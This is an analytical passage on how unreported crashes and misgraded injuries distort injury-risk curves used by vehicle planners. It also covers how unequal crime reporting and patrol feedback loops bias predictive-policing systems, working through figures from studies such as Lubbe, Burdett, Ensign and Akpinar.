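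The next table shows how much the slope changes if reporting improves with speed. The car and pedestrian are the same as before, with true coefficients c0 = 4 and c1 = 0.2, and we assume that the police record every serious injury. The recording rates for other cases are invented. The last column comes from a straight line fitted to the log odds at the four speeds, weighted equally. A real regression would give more weight to speeds with more crashes.

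| Car's speed | Share of other cases recorded | True H | H among recorded cases | H from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 25% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 30 km/h | 50% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 50 km/h | 80% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 70 km/h | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The fitted c0 is about 2.5 instead of 4, and c1 is about 0.11 instead of 0.2. The curve is far too high at low speeds and slightly too low at 70 km/h, even though the police missed nobody at that speed. A logistic curve with one input has only two coefficients, so the missing slow crashes also distort its estimates for fast ones.

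A curve this flat can change which path a planner chooses. Suppose one path has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h, and another has a 4 per cent chance of hitting the same pedestrian at 30 km/h. With the true H, the risks are 0.0041 and 0.0033, so the slower path is safer. With the fitted curve, they are 0.0053 and 0.0067, so the planner would take the faster path if the two were otherwise equal, because the curve understates how much braking reduces the risk. If only the intercept had moved by 0.48, the slower path would still have had the lower risk.

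### Curves with and without the uninjured

Databases built for injury research often exclude mild crashes by rule. GIDAS teams investigate a crash only when the police report at least one injured person. The US Crash Investigation Sampling System covers only crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, points out that such rules exclude many uninjured people, so their data are missing not at random, and proposes a way to estimate how many there are.

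In *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024) measured how an injury risk curve changes when people are missing from the data. They call a curve *conditional* if it gives the risk of injury in crashes that met the sampling rule, and *unconditional* if it gives the risk in any crash. Their data covered 2,235 belted front-seat occupants of modern, well-performing cars in GIDAS.

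To estimate how many uninjured people were missing, they assumed that very fast crashes nearly always hurt somebody, so GIDAS had missed few of those. Of the uninjured occupants, they kept only those in roughly the fastest quarter of crashes. They fitted an exponential distribution to the speeds of these crashes and extended it down to zero to see how many uninjured people there should have been in slower ones. They then added these estimated cases to the injured ones and refitted the risk curves using an ordered probit, a relative of logistic regression that handles all the MAIS grades together.

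The table gives the impact speeds, in km/h, at which each curve reaches a 10 per cent risk. In a near-side crash, another car hits the side where the occupant is sitting.

| Crash type | MAIS2+, conditional | MAIS2+, unconditional | MAIS3+, conditional | MAIS3+, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 5 | 25 | 120 | 75 |
| Near-side | 25 | 45 | 140 | 70 |
| Far-side | 50 | 55 | 120 | 75 |
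| Front into object | Curve too flat | 20 | Curve too flat | 70 |

The conditional curves are flatter, so they overstate the risk of moderate injury in slow crashes and understate the risk of serious injury in fast ones. A government that would accept a 10 per cent risk of serious injury (MAIS3+) in near-side crashes would conclude from the conditional curve that cars could safely hit each other at 140 km/h, twice the speed given by the unconditional curve.

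Leaving out uninjured people can make fast crashes look less dangerous, even though it can only raise the share of people with injuries at any given speed. The low estimates come from fitting a simple curve across all speeds, as in the pedestrian example, where the missing slow cases lowered the slope.

Lubbe and colleagues regard the unconditional curves as clearly more realistic, and US data offer some support. Their 70 km/h for near-side crashes is close to the 71 km/h that Doecke and colleagues found for side crashes in those data. The number of people they added is much less certain. For every uninjured person above the cut-off speed t, the method adds e^(λt) − 1 people below it, where λ is the rate at which uninjured cases decline as speed rises. With the published values, that is about 8 people in head-on crashes and about 110 in far-side crashes, but the far-side figure ranges from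 about 20 to more than 800 across the 95 per cent interval for λ. Lubbe and colleagues also acknowledge that their cut-off is arbitrary and that other distributions are plausible.

The twofold difference does not apply directly to a planner fitted to CRSS. Unlike GIDAS, CRSS includes damage-only crashes if the police wrote a report, so it has some of the uninjured people that the conditional curves lack. The planner's error should be of the same kind but smaller. Lubbe and colleagues studied only people in cars, and the police may miss a different share of pedestrians.

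In the telephone survey, the police had not heard about 49.1 per cent of the crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 10.2 per cent of those that injured a driver. The pedestrian figure comes from only 53 crashes, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 29.8 to 68.4 per cent, but even the lower end is well above the figure for drivers. If the missing pedestrians mostly had mild injuries, Geisslinger and colleagues' curve for unprotected road users is inflated more than their curve for people in vehicles, and the planner protects pedestrians somewhat more than its designers intended. A system that counted recorded crashes to decide where pedestrians need protection would instead protect them too little, because nearly half of the crashes that injured them would be missing.

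## Injuries recorded at the wrong severity

Police may record a crash but get the severity of the injuries wrong. They miss some serious injuries and classify as serious many that turn out to be minor. Even if these errors cancel out in the annual total, a model learning which crashes hurt people most will learn from both.

### Two readings of one table

Statisticians describe such errors with a misclassification matrix, which has a row for each true grade i and a column for each recorded grade j. Each entry is P(S* = j | S = i), the probability that a case of true grade i is recorded as grade j, so each row adds up to 1. Dividing the case counts by their column totals instead gives P(S = i | S* = j), the probability that a case recorded as j truly has grade i. NHTSA's conversion tables, which the agency calls translators, contain these column probabilities.

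Burdett and colleagues published Wisconsin counts that allow both readings. They come from crash reports matched to hospital data for 2009 to 2016. Without the people graded K, and with the grades merged into two groups, the counts are:

| | Police grade A | Police grade B, C or O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS3+ | 7,672 | 5,250 | 12,922 |
| MAIS 1 or 2 | 13,656 | 144,922 | 158,578 |
| Total | 21,328 | 150,172 | 171,500 |

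Reading across the top row, officers gave an A to 59 per cent of the seriously injured. Reading down the first column, only 36 per cent of the people with an A had a serious injury. Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

P(S = i | S* = j) = P(S* = j | S = i) × P(S = i) / P(S* = j)

The term P(S = i) is the mix of injuries among the people whom officers graded. The row probabilities describe how officers grade a given injury, and they could in principle be the same on a village street and a motorway. The column probabilities depend on the mix as well. Suppose officers everywhere gave an A to 59.4 per cent of serious injuries and 8.6 per cent of others, as they did in Wisconsin:

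| Share of people with MAIS3+ | Share of A grades that are MAIS3+ |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12% |
| 7.5% (Wisconsin) | 36% |
| 20% | 63% |

An A would be correct about one time in eight where most crashes are slow, and nearly two times in three where a fifth of the people have serious injuries. A translator built in one of these places would be very inaccurate in the other, even though officers recorded injuries the same way in both.

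Something like this happened on a small scale in Wisconsin. Until 2016 the state defined an A as any injury that stopped a person from walking, driving or carrying on as before. In 2017 it adopted the federal list of specific injuries. The share of seriously injured people who got an A rose from 59 to 69 per cent, while the share of others who got one stayed at 8.6 per cent. Burdett and colleagues measured overestimation as the share of A grades with a MAIS of 1 or 2. This fell only from about 64 to 62.5 per cent, because serious injuries had dropped from 7.5 to 7.0 per cent of the linked cases. Had that share stayed at 7.5 per cent, overestimation would have fallen to about 60.5 per cent.

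One year of data is not enough to show that the new definition caused the improvement. *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments* (Burdett, Bill and Noyce, 2022) followed the state's records to 2019 and found no significant effect of the definition. If that test measured overestimation, as the rest of the study did, it could have missed officers getting better at recognising serious injuries.

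The same study compared 520 police agencies and found that 45 to 90 per cent of A grades were overestimates, depending on the agency. Some of this variation may come from the mix of injuries rather than from differential error. The error rates above would make 45 per cent of A grades overestimates where 15 per cent of people had serious injuries, and 90 per cent where 1.6 per cent did. Small agencies also give few A grades, so their percentages vary more by chance. Officers' habits probably explain part of the rest. Among county sheriffs' offices, overestimation rose with the county's population and fell with the number of crashes the office reported, which the researchers attributed to workload and experience. Earlier research cited by Burdett and colleagues found that age, gender, crash type and time of day affect officers' grades, and that officers overestimate more often when there is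 a lot of blood.

Row probabilities do not always carry over from one dataset to another either. Wisconsin officers gave an A to 6 per cent of people with MAIS 1 and 24 per cent of people with MAIS 2, so the combined rate of 8.6 per cent depends on the mix of the two groups. The rate also depends on who is in the data. The Wisconsin file contains only people with medical records, whereas Wang's national sample of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing includes many people who had no injury. In the national counts, officers gave an A to 48 per cent of serious cases but only 2 per cent of all others, excluding people graded K or of unknown severity.

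Rafe and Das (2026), in *CHOIR*, do not assume that a matrix from one jurisdiction holds in another. They tested severity models on 4.04 million Texas crashes, and for each driver their method gives a range of grades that should contain the police grade 90 per cent of the time. To cover the medical severity too, an analyst specifies how many grades the police might be off by and widens the range by that amount. This avoids borrowing a matrix but makes the ranges much less precise. For motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers, the ranges spanned 3.6 to 4.6 of the five grades on average before any widening. Allowing for an error of one grade either way could add up to two more, so the range would often cover all five grades.

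### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

NHTSA's older translator for people outside cars, which Wang reprints, has these columns:

| True severity | O | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 0 | 73.7% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| MAIS 1 | 23.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
| MAIS 2 | 2.2% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| MAIS3+ or death | 0.5% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 36.0% |

About 26 per cent of the people whom police coded as uninjured had an injury. Of the people they coded A, which then meant "incapacitating", 32 per cent had only a minor injury.

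The data are from 1982 to 1986, when both scales were defined differently. NHTSA still used the table to estimate 2019 crash costs, because its current crash investigations do not show how police grades relate to MAIS for people outside cars. Wang constructed an update from a modern table for all road users in crashes outside the tow-away sample. He multiplied each entry by the ratio of the old entry for people outside cars to the old entry for everyone, then rescaled the columns to add up to 1. This works only if people outside cars still differ from other road users as they did in the 1980s. NHTSA's cost analysts kept the old table because cars now protect their occupants much better, while pedestrians are about as vulnerable as before. In Wang's update, the serious share is 51 per cent for A, 9.5 per cent for B and 6 per cent for C.

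The choice of table matters when an analyst applies it to actual pedestrians. The Carolina Center for Health Informatics' *Law Enforcement-Based Injury Severity Rating for Injured Pedestrians* (2019) gives police grades and hospital-based MAIS grades for 664 pedestrians hurt or killed in North Carolina in 2017. Eighteen of them had a K. For the others, the two translators imply these numbers of serious cases:

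| Police grade | Pedestrians | Expected MAIS3+, old table | Expected MAIS3+, updated table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 28 | 39 |
| B | 300 | 19 | 29 |
| C | 248 | 9 | 15 |
| O | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 646 | 56 | 83 |

Under either table, about half of the expected serious cases lie outside grade A. A person graded B is unlikely to have a serious injury, but there are almost four times as many Bs as As. If a designer used A as the label for serious injury, then by the old table the label would miss about 28 seriously hurt pedestrians and wrongly include 49 others.

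The hospital diagnoses put 80 pedestrians at MAIS3+: 64 at grade 3, four at grade 4 and 12 at grade 5. Some of the 18 pedestrians coded K (killed) are probably among them. The number of other pedestrians with serious injuries is therefore between 62, if all 18 are included, and 80, if none are. The old table's figure of 56 is below that range, and the updated table's 83 is just above it.

Police grades look more accurate in total than individually. Officers gave a K or an A to 95 pedestrians, or 14 per cent, while 12 per cent had MAIS3+ injuries, and the Center concluded that KABCO appears broadly effective. But the totals can agree because overestimates in grade A offset serious injuries graded B or C. The Center published no cross-tabulation of the two scales, but its figures on hospital stays allow a rough check. Of the pedestrians graded A, 46 per cent entered hospital as inpatients or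 died there, compared with 13 per cent for B and 5 per cent for C. If these rates, which come from a slightly different group of 616 people, are applied to the counts above, nearly 60 per cent of the pedestrians who were admitted or died in hospital had a grade other than A. The Center also found traumatic brain injuries in 11 per cent of pedestrians graded B.

### From wrong grades to a wrong risk curve

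Let s be the probability that a serious injury gets an A, and f the probability that any other case does. If neither depends on speed, the share of people with an A at delta-v v is

P(A | v) = f + (s − f) × H(v)

With the Wisconsin rates, this share stays between 8.6 and 59.4 per cent, whatever the true risk. The next table calculates it for the pedestrian curve from the earlier sections, with c0 = 4 and c1 = 0.2, assuming that every crash is in the file. The third column shows what a model would learn if its designer counted each A as serious. The last column shows what it would learn if the designer instead used a translator made from the Wisconsin counts, which gives each person with an A a 36 per cent chance of serious injury and everyone else a 3.5 per cent chance.

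| Car's speed | True H | Learned from A grades | Learned from translated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 30 km/h | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 50 km/h | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 70 km/h | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Translation flattens the curve further because it assigns every A the same 36 per cent, whatever the speed. The true figure would be about 18 per cent at 10 km/h and 84 per cent at 70 km/h. Methods for training on noisy labels can undo some of this flattening if s and f are known.

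The flattening is enough to reverse the planner's choice between the two paths in the previous section. Calculated from A grades, the risk is 0.0038 for the 2 per cent chance of a collision at 50 km/h and 0.0051 for the 4 per cent chance at 30 km/h. Calculated from translated grades, the risks are 0.0019 and 0.0031. The planner would choose the faster path in both cases, as it did when slow crashes were missing, even though this file is complete.

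The speeds keep the same order in all three columns because s is larger than f. There is some evidence that models trained on crash data preserve such an order. *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) compared a model's predicted severity with the Injury Severity Score from a linked trauma registry. The score adds the squares of the AIS grades for a patient's three worst-injured body regions. Higher predicted severity generally went with higher scores. That would be enough for deciding which crash reports to review first, but a planner that multiplies H by the probability of a collision also requires accurate differences between the estimates.

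### When the ranking itself reverses

When error rates differ between types of crash, the records can rank the types in the wrong order of severity. Suppose 30 per cent of people in head-on crashes and 20 per cent of people in other crashes have serious injuries. If officers recognise 40 per cent of the serious injuries after head-on crashes and 70 per cent after other crashes, and never record a lesser injury as serious, the recorded rates of serious injury will be 12 and 14 per cent, making head-on crashes look safer.

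Alzaffin, Kaye and colleagues (2023), in *A data fusion approach of police-hospital linked data to examine injury severity*, found a disagreement of this kind in Abu Dhabi. They classified 6,333 casualty crashes from 2015 to 2019 once by the police categories of non-severe, severe and fatal, and once by whether linked records showed no hospital stay, a hospital stay or a death. They fitted the same type of model to each classification, an ordered probit that lets the effects of risk factors vary between crashes. Head-on collisions were associated with high severity in the hospital-linked model but with low severity in the police model. In the police model, angle collisions and crashes in remote areas were also associated with low severity, which the researchers considered counterintuitive.

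They attribute the reversal to misclassified police grades. An error that was the same for every crash type is unlikely to have caused it, because for a yes-or-no outcome such an error preserves the order as long as s exceeds f. More likely, the error differed by crash type. Hospital admission is also an imperfect standard, because it can depend on a patient's age or the distance to a hospital, and the two versions defined severity differently. Still, the physics of head-on crashes supports the linked model. A planner that learned the police version would have treated a head-on collision as the milder option.

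### Police and hospital counts of the injured

Police in New Jersey recorded injuries in more child passengers than hospitals did. *Congruency of Crash- and Hospital- Reported Injuries Among Child Passengers* (Sartin and colleagues, 2024) linked crash and hospital records for 84,060 passengers under 13 in crashes between 2017 and 2019. Crash reports listed 7,858 of them (9 per cent) with at least a "possible" injury, while hospital records showed an injury for 2,577 (3 per cent). The two sources also disagreed about which part of the body was hurt and how badly.

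Sartin and colleagues conclude that crash reports overestimated the number of injured children. They are probably right, though the threefold gap may exaggerate the overestimate. Most of the documented injuries were minor, according to a hospital press release that Carrier Management reprinted, and a child whose parents treat a bruise at home will appear only in the police file. But many people recorded with a possible injury (code C) have none. In Wang's updated table for belted occupants in crashes outside the tow-away sample, the share was 54 per cent.

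This is consistent with the finding that police files miss about a third of people with MAIS 1 injuries. Those people were mostly in unreported crashes, whereas the New Jersey children were all in reported ones. A police file can omit people injured in unreported crashes and also record uninjured people in reported crashes as injured. Its injury count will be too high or too low depending on which error is larger.

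Brubacher, Chan and Erdelyi (2019), in *Injury severity in police collision reports correlates poorly*, separated missing reports from wrong severity grades by linking driver and hospital records in British Columbia for 2005 to 2015. Of the drivers who needed a hospital stay after a crash, 36 per cent had a police report of major injury. This is the product of two rates: police attended 65 per cent of these drivers' crashes, and reported a major injury in 55 per cent of the cases they attended. If police had attended every crash and graded the extra cases equally well, the figure would have risen to about 55 per cent.

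Once again the totals agreed better than the individual cases. Across all road users, police counted 70 major injuries for every 100 crash survivors who stayed in hospital. That is well above 36 per cent because 44 per cent of the drivers with a "major injury" in the police report did not need a hospital stay, and counting them partly offsets the hospitalised survivors whose injuries police did not record as major.

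### Britain's injury-based records

British police traditionally decided for themselves whether a casualty was seriously or slightly injured. Many forces now use injury-based recording, in which an officer picks the casualty's injuries from a fixed list and software sets the severity by the worst one. The list in the Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* (2024) has 19 non-fatal entries. Internal injuries and a broken neck are "very serious", a fractured pelvis is "moderately serious", and a broken arm or lower leg is "less serious". All of these count as serious, while whiplash, bruises and sprains count as slight.

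Every force that uses the list therefore records the pedestrian with the broken fibula as a serious casualty. An officer may still record the driver with sore ribs and a ruptured spleen as slight, because the officer can't select an internal injury that nobody has noticed. With the list, officers no longer have to judge which injuries count as serious, but they still have to identify the injury.

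By the end of 2024, 33 forces had adopted injury-based recording. An early analysis suggested that the switch to the two main systems had raised Britain's recorded total of serious injuries by 5 to 15 per cent. After the switch, the number of serious casualties recorded by London's Metropolitan Police rose markedly, but the number was more stable in Durham, a small force that says it was already checking each casualty's severity extensively. A model trained on the raw national file could treat these changes in recording as changes in danger.

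To make the figures comparable, the Office for National Statistics developed a logistic regression, which the Department for Transport's *Update to severity adjustments methodology* describes. In outline, if P is the probability that police record a casualty as serious,

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a_f + b_f·t + d_f·I + β·x

Here f is the police force, t is time, and I is 1 under injury-based recording and 0 otherwise. The inputs x include the type of road user, the weather and whether an officer attended. Each force has its own starting level (a_f), trend (b_f) and effect of switching (d_f). To adjust an old record, statisticians set I to 1 and calculate P. The Department publishes the result for every casualty since 2004, so a researcher can use a probability of, say, 0.3 in place of the label "slight".

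A force that has not switched provides no data on d_f, so the model assigns it the median force's effect. Suppose such a force recorded 150 of 1,000 casualties as serious, and the median effect multiplies the odds of a serious record by 1.3. The adjusted count is 187. If the force resembles Durham and would see almost no change, the adjustment has added about 37 serious injuries that an injury-based system would not have recorded. The Department acknowledges that the median is unlikely to suit every force, and regards comparisons of totals between forces as less certain than trends.

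The method also assumes that switching has a similar effect for all types of road user. If officers used to underrate cyclists' fractures more than drivers' chest injuries, applying the same adjustment to both groups would leave part of that difference in place.

The adjusted figures also depend on other modelling choices. Replacing an earlier method with the regression raised the adjusted number of serious casualties by 9 per cent for 2013 but only 1 per cent for 2018. Data from Northamptonshire, which switched in 2024, had a large effect on the model. The Department for Transport does not yet fully understand this effect, and it treated the force as if it had not switched for the 2024 statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation has nonetheless judged the adjusted figures good enough to be accredited official statistics. They estimate what an injury-based police system would have recorded,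 which still differs noticeably from what a hospital would have found.

For 2024, the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) covers 101,476 casualties in injury-based forces. Of these, 1,229 died, 21,110 had serious injuries and 79,137 had slight ones. About 61 per cent of the serious casualties were in the "less serious" group, and the proportion differs by road user. These are the shares of recorded casualties outside London's Metropolitan Police, whose officers entered about a quarter of injuries as "other":

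| Worst recorded injury | Pedestrians | Car occupants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Very serious | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| Moderately serious | 4.6% | 4.6% | 1.0 |
| Less serious | 21.8% | 8.8% | 2.5 |
| Slight | 66.3% | 82.0% | 0.8 |

An injured pedestrian is 1.8 times as likely as an injured car occupant to be in the official "serious" category. If the category started at "moderately serious", the ratio would be 1.2, because many of the pedestrians' serious injuries are broken lower legs and less severe head injuries, which would no longer count. Even if officers made no errors, a planner trained on the official category would protect pedestrians considerably more, relative to car occupants, than one trained on the same records with the higher threshold.

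## Crime records and the predictions trained on them

A hospital file can often reveal when police have misjudged an injury. Most crimes leave no such second record, so researchers estimate what police files miss by asking the public about crimes they have suffered. These gaps matter when police send patrols to places where a model trained on these files predicts high crime, because they are then using the prediction as an estimate of harm.

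### Reports, records and arrests

Most crimes enter a police database only if a victim or witness reports them and the police then decide to record them. If Y crimes happen in a district, people report a share v of them, and the police record a share c of the reports, then the database contains Y × v × c crimes. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, cite research in which victims and witnesses made about 80 per cent of crime reports and police at the scene made about 6 per cent.

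Victims may not report a crime because it seems trivial, because they think the police can do nothing, or because they fear or know the offender. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite US survey figures showing that in 2018 victims reported 63 per cent of robberies, 61 per cent of aggravated assaults, 38 per cent of simple assaults and 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Trust in the police also varies between neighbourhoods. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm, suggests that this variation may bias crime records more than police conduct does, though nobody knows how the two compare.

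Police may decline to record a crime for lack of evidence or out of prejudice, and some have discouraged victims from filing complaints so that serious-crime figures stay low. In research on Kensington that Wu and Frias-Martinez cite, police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

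Different rates of reporting and recording can produce the same crime count. If people report 80 of 100 crimes in a district and the police record half of those reports, the district ends up with 40 records. A district where people report 50 of 100 crimes and the police record four-fifths of the reports also ends up with 40. A victim survey would show the difference in reporting but would not measure recording. Wu and Frias-Martinez treat reporting and recording as a single filter because local police almost never provide the data needed to separate them.

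An arrest also requires the police to identify and detain a suspect. US courts use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but developers train these tools on new arrests. Some researchers consider arrests for violent crime a nearly unbiased measure of offending, partly because police have less discretion over them than over drug arrests.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The share that led to an arrest varied widely:

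| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the racial gap comes from differences between places. For simple assault, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of cases in Memphis and 54 per cent in and around Nashville, with similar rates for Black and White offenders within each area. But Memphis had 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They could not separate these explanations with their data. Some agencies may also have left out incidents without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates.

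Location alone can change a risk tool's prediction. Suppose two people each have a 40 per cent chance of committing an assault that the police record. At the rates above, the chance of a new arrest is about 10 per cent in Memphis and 22 per cent in Nashville. A tool trained on arrests would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

These rates leave out crimes that the police never heard about. To account for them, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, used the national victim survey to estimate the chance that somebody reports a crime with given characteristics, such as the weapon, the injury and the ages of those involved. If that chance is 50 per cent, each such crime in the police file counts as two. They estimated that the police learn of about half of violent offences, and that about one in five violent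 offences leads to an arrest. Racial differences in arrest were mostly small once the researchers accounted for unreported crimes and the characteristics of each crime. The method assumes that similar crimes have the same reporting rate in the survey and in the police data. It also assumes that the police record every crime they learn of, so it does not correct for reported crimes that they leave out of their records.

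The share of crimes that lead to an arrest differs by offence, which would distort a measure of harm based on arrests. Multiplying the 2018 reporting rates by the average arrest rates across the 16 states gives a rough chance of arrest of 38 per cent for an aggravated assault, 22 per cent for a robbery and 7 per cent for a rape. If aggravated assaults and rapes were equally common, a cost function that counted arrests would register about five times as many assaults as rapes.

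### How patrols produce records

Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined the consequences by simulating PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen. They trained it on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California, and used public health data to build a synthetic population of likely drug users for comparison. When crimes found by the simulated patrols were added to the training data, PredPol kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true rates. Lum (2017) argues in *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing* that police records over-represent certain demographic groups, and that forecasts based on them lead to further action against communities with a history of over-policing.

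Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why with a model of two districts. Suppose a patrol in district A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a patrol in district B has an 11 per cent chance. The police have 1,000 patrols per round and begin with 500 in each district. After each round, they divide the next 1,000 in proportion to the crimes just found. Ignoring chance, this happens:

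| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

In round 2 the allocation is right, since B has 52.4 per cent of the crime and gets 52.4 per cent of the patrols. But B then yields more discoveries both because it has slightly more crime and because it has more patrols. The system attributes the whole difference to crime, so B's advantage grows by another 10 per cent each round.

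If both districts had the same crime rate, the loop would preserve any initial imbalance in patrols. With 600 patrols in A, 400 in B, and a 10 per cent chance that each patrol discovers a crime, officers would find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Allocating the next patrols in proportion to these records would again send 600 to A and 400 to B, so the split would seem correct.

The drift can be much slower than in the table, where the system uses only records from the latest round. Ensign and colleagues prove that a system that keeps all its records also ends up sending all patrols to B. But if it starts with 50 records per district, it accumulates roughly 150,000 records before B gets two-thirds of the patrols. PredPol falls between these extremes because it gives recent crimes more weight and trains on a limited period.

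Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in district A and 10 per cent in district B, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find in A and 10 per cent of those in B. If the crime rates are equal, the two districts then contribute equally to the records. In simulations with the Oakland data, this kept PredPol's allocation close to the true crime rates, though the results were very noisy. The simulations assumed that patrols discover crime at each district's true rate, and the researchers warn that the remedy may fail if this assumption is wrong.

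Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. The next table shows B's long-run share of patrols, calculated with Ensign and colleagues' formula and assuming that the system keeps all its records. In the first two rows, residents report crime at the true rate. In the last row, the districts have equal crime, but A's residents report it half as often as B's.

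| Crime rate in A and B | Correct share for B | Discoveries only | Reports only | Both, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 52% | 54% |
| 10% and 30% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 82% |
| 10% and 10%, fewer reports from A | 50% | Depends on the starting records | 67% | 67% |

Accurate reports remove nearly all of the error when the districts are similar, but less of it when the districts differ greatly. In the last row, patrols neither increase nor reduce the error. They find crimes in the same two-to-one ratio as the reports used to dispatch them, so their discoveries appear to confirm the reports.

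Patrols can also affect whether people report crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite evidence that people whom the police have stopped or questioned become less likely to report later crimes, especially if they are poor or African American. In Milwaukee, calls to the police fell after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man, particularly in Black neighbourhoods. If heavy patrolling reduces reporting, the reports are no longer an independent check.

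With a real city's crime pattern, the drift can favour different neighbourhoods over time. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with two simpler hot-spot methods, which map the density of crimes over the past month or year. They tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether the system received residents' reports as well as patrols' discoveries.

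PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and was usually the fairest between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, and by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the records covered only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when they covered all crimes.

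Semsar and colleagues treat recorded crime as all the crime that occurred, and they give every crime a 40 per cent chance of being reported. Because this rate is the same in every neighbourhood, the simulation can't show the effects of unequal reporting. It also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. The results are better evidence of how the methods respond to feedback than of which parts of Baltimore a real system would over-police.

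### The vendors' defence

Developers of these systems object that the feedback studies model data their systems do not use. PredPol has said that its predictions exclude drug offences, traffic citations and arrests. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, has said that it models property and violent crime from victims' reports. Developers also expect patrols to deter crime rather than produce arrests. Akpinar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in long-standing ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime.

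This answers the feedback loop problem well, because patrols can have little effect on the next prediction if they add very few records. It does not address the problem in the last row of the table above, where districts report the same crime at different rates. Akpinar and colleagues tested that problem by simulating a city in which the police learned about crime only from victims.

The researchers modelled their simulated city on Bogotá, whose chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 urban districts. In the survey for the first half of 2014, the share of respondents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5 to 18 per cent across districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent. The researchers generated six years of crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random until only the reported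 share remained.

For the predictions they used a self-exciting point process, the type of model behind PredPol. It treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the chance of others nearby. The expected rate of crime at location (x, y) and time t is

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − t_k, x − x_k, y − y_k)

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier crimes k. The function g shrinks with time and distance. Akpinar and colleagues fitted the model to about four years of data and predicted crime in squares of one kilometre by one kilometre for each of the next 189 days. The 50 squares with the highest predictions, about 5.7 per cent of the city, became that day's hot spots. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

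Trained on every crime, the model gave each district about the right number of hot spots. Trained on reported crimes, it gave Usaquén, where victims reported 13 per cent of crimes, only 20 per cent of the correct number on average. Kennedy, with a reporting rate of 28 per cent, got 126 per cent, or about 3.3 squares too many each day. The model also required different amounts of true crime before it selected a square:

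| District | Crimes reported | Lowest true daily crime rate in a selected square, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |

With complete data, the figure was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. With reported crimes, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime to be selected as one in Kennedy. This exceeds the 1.9-fold difference in reporting rates, perhaps because Kennedy had many selected squares and the measure uses the lowest value among them. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors do not depend on the earthquake-style model. They do not match differences in wealth either, since Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts and the districts with too many predicted hot spots ranged from working class to middle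 class.

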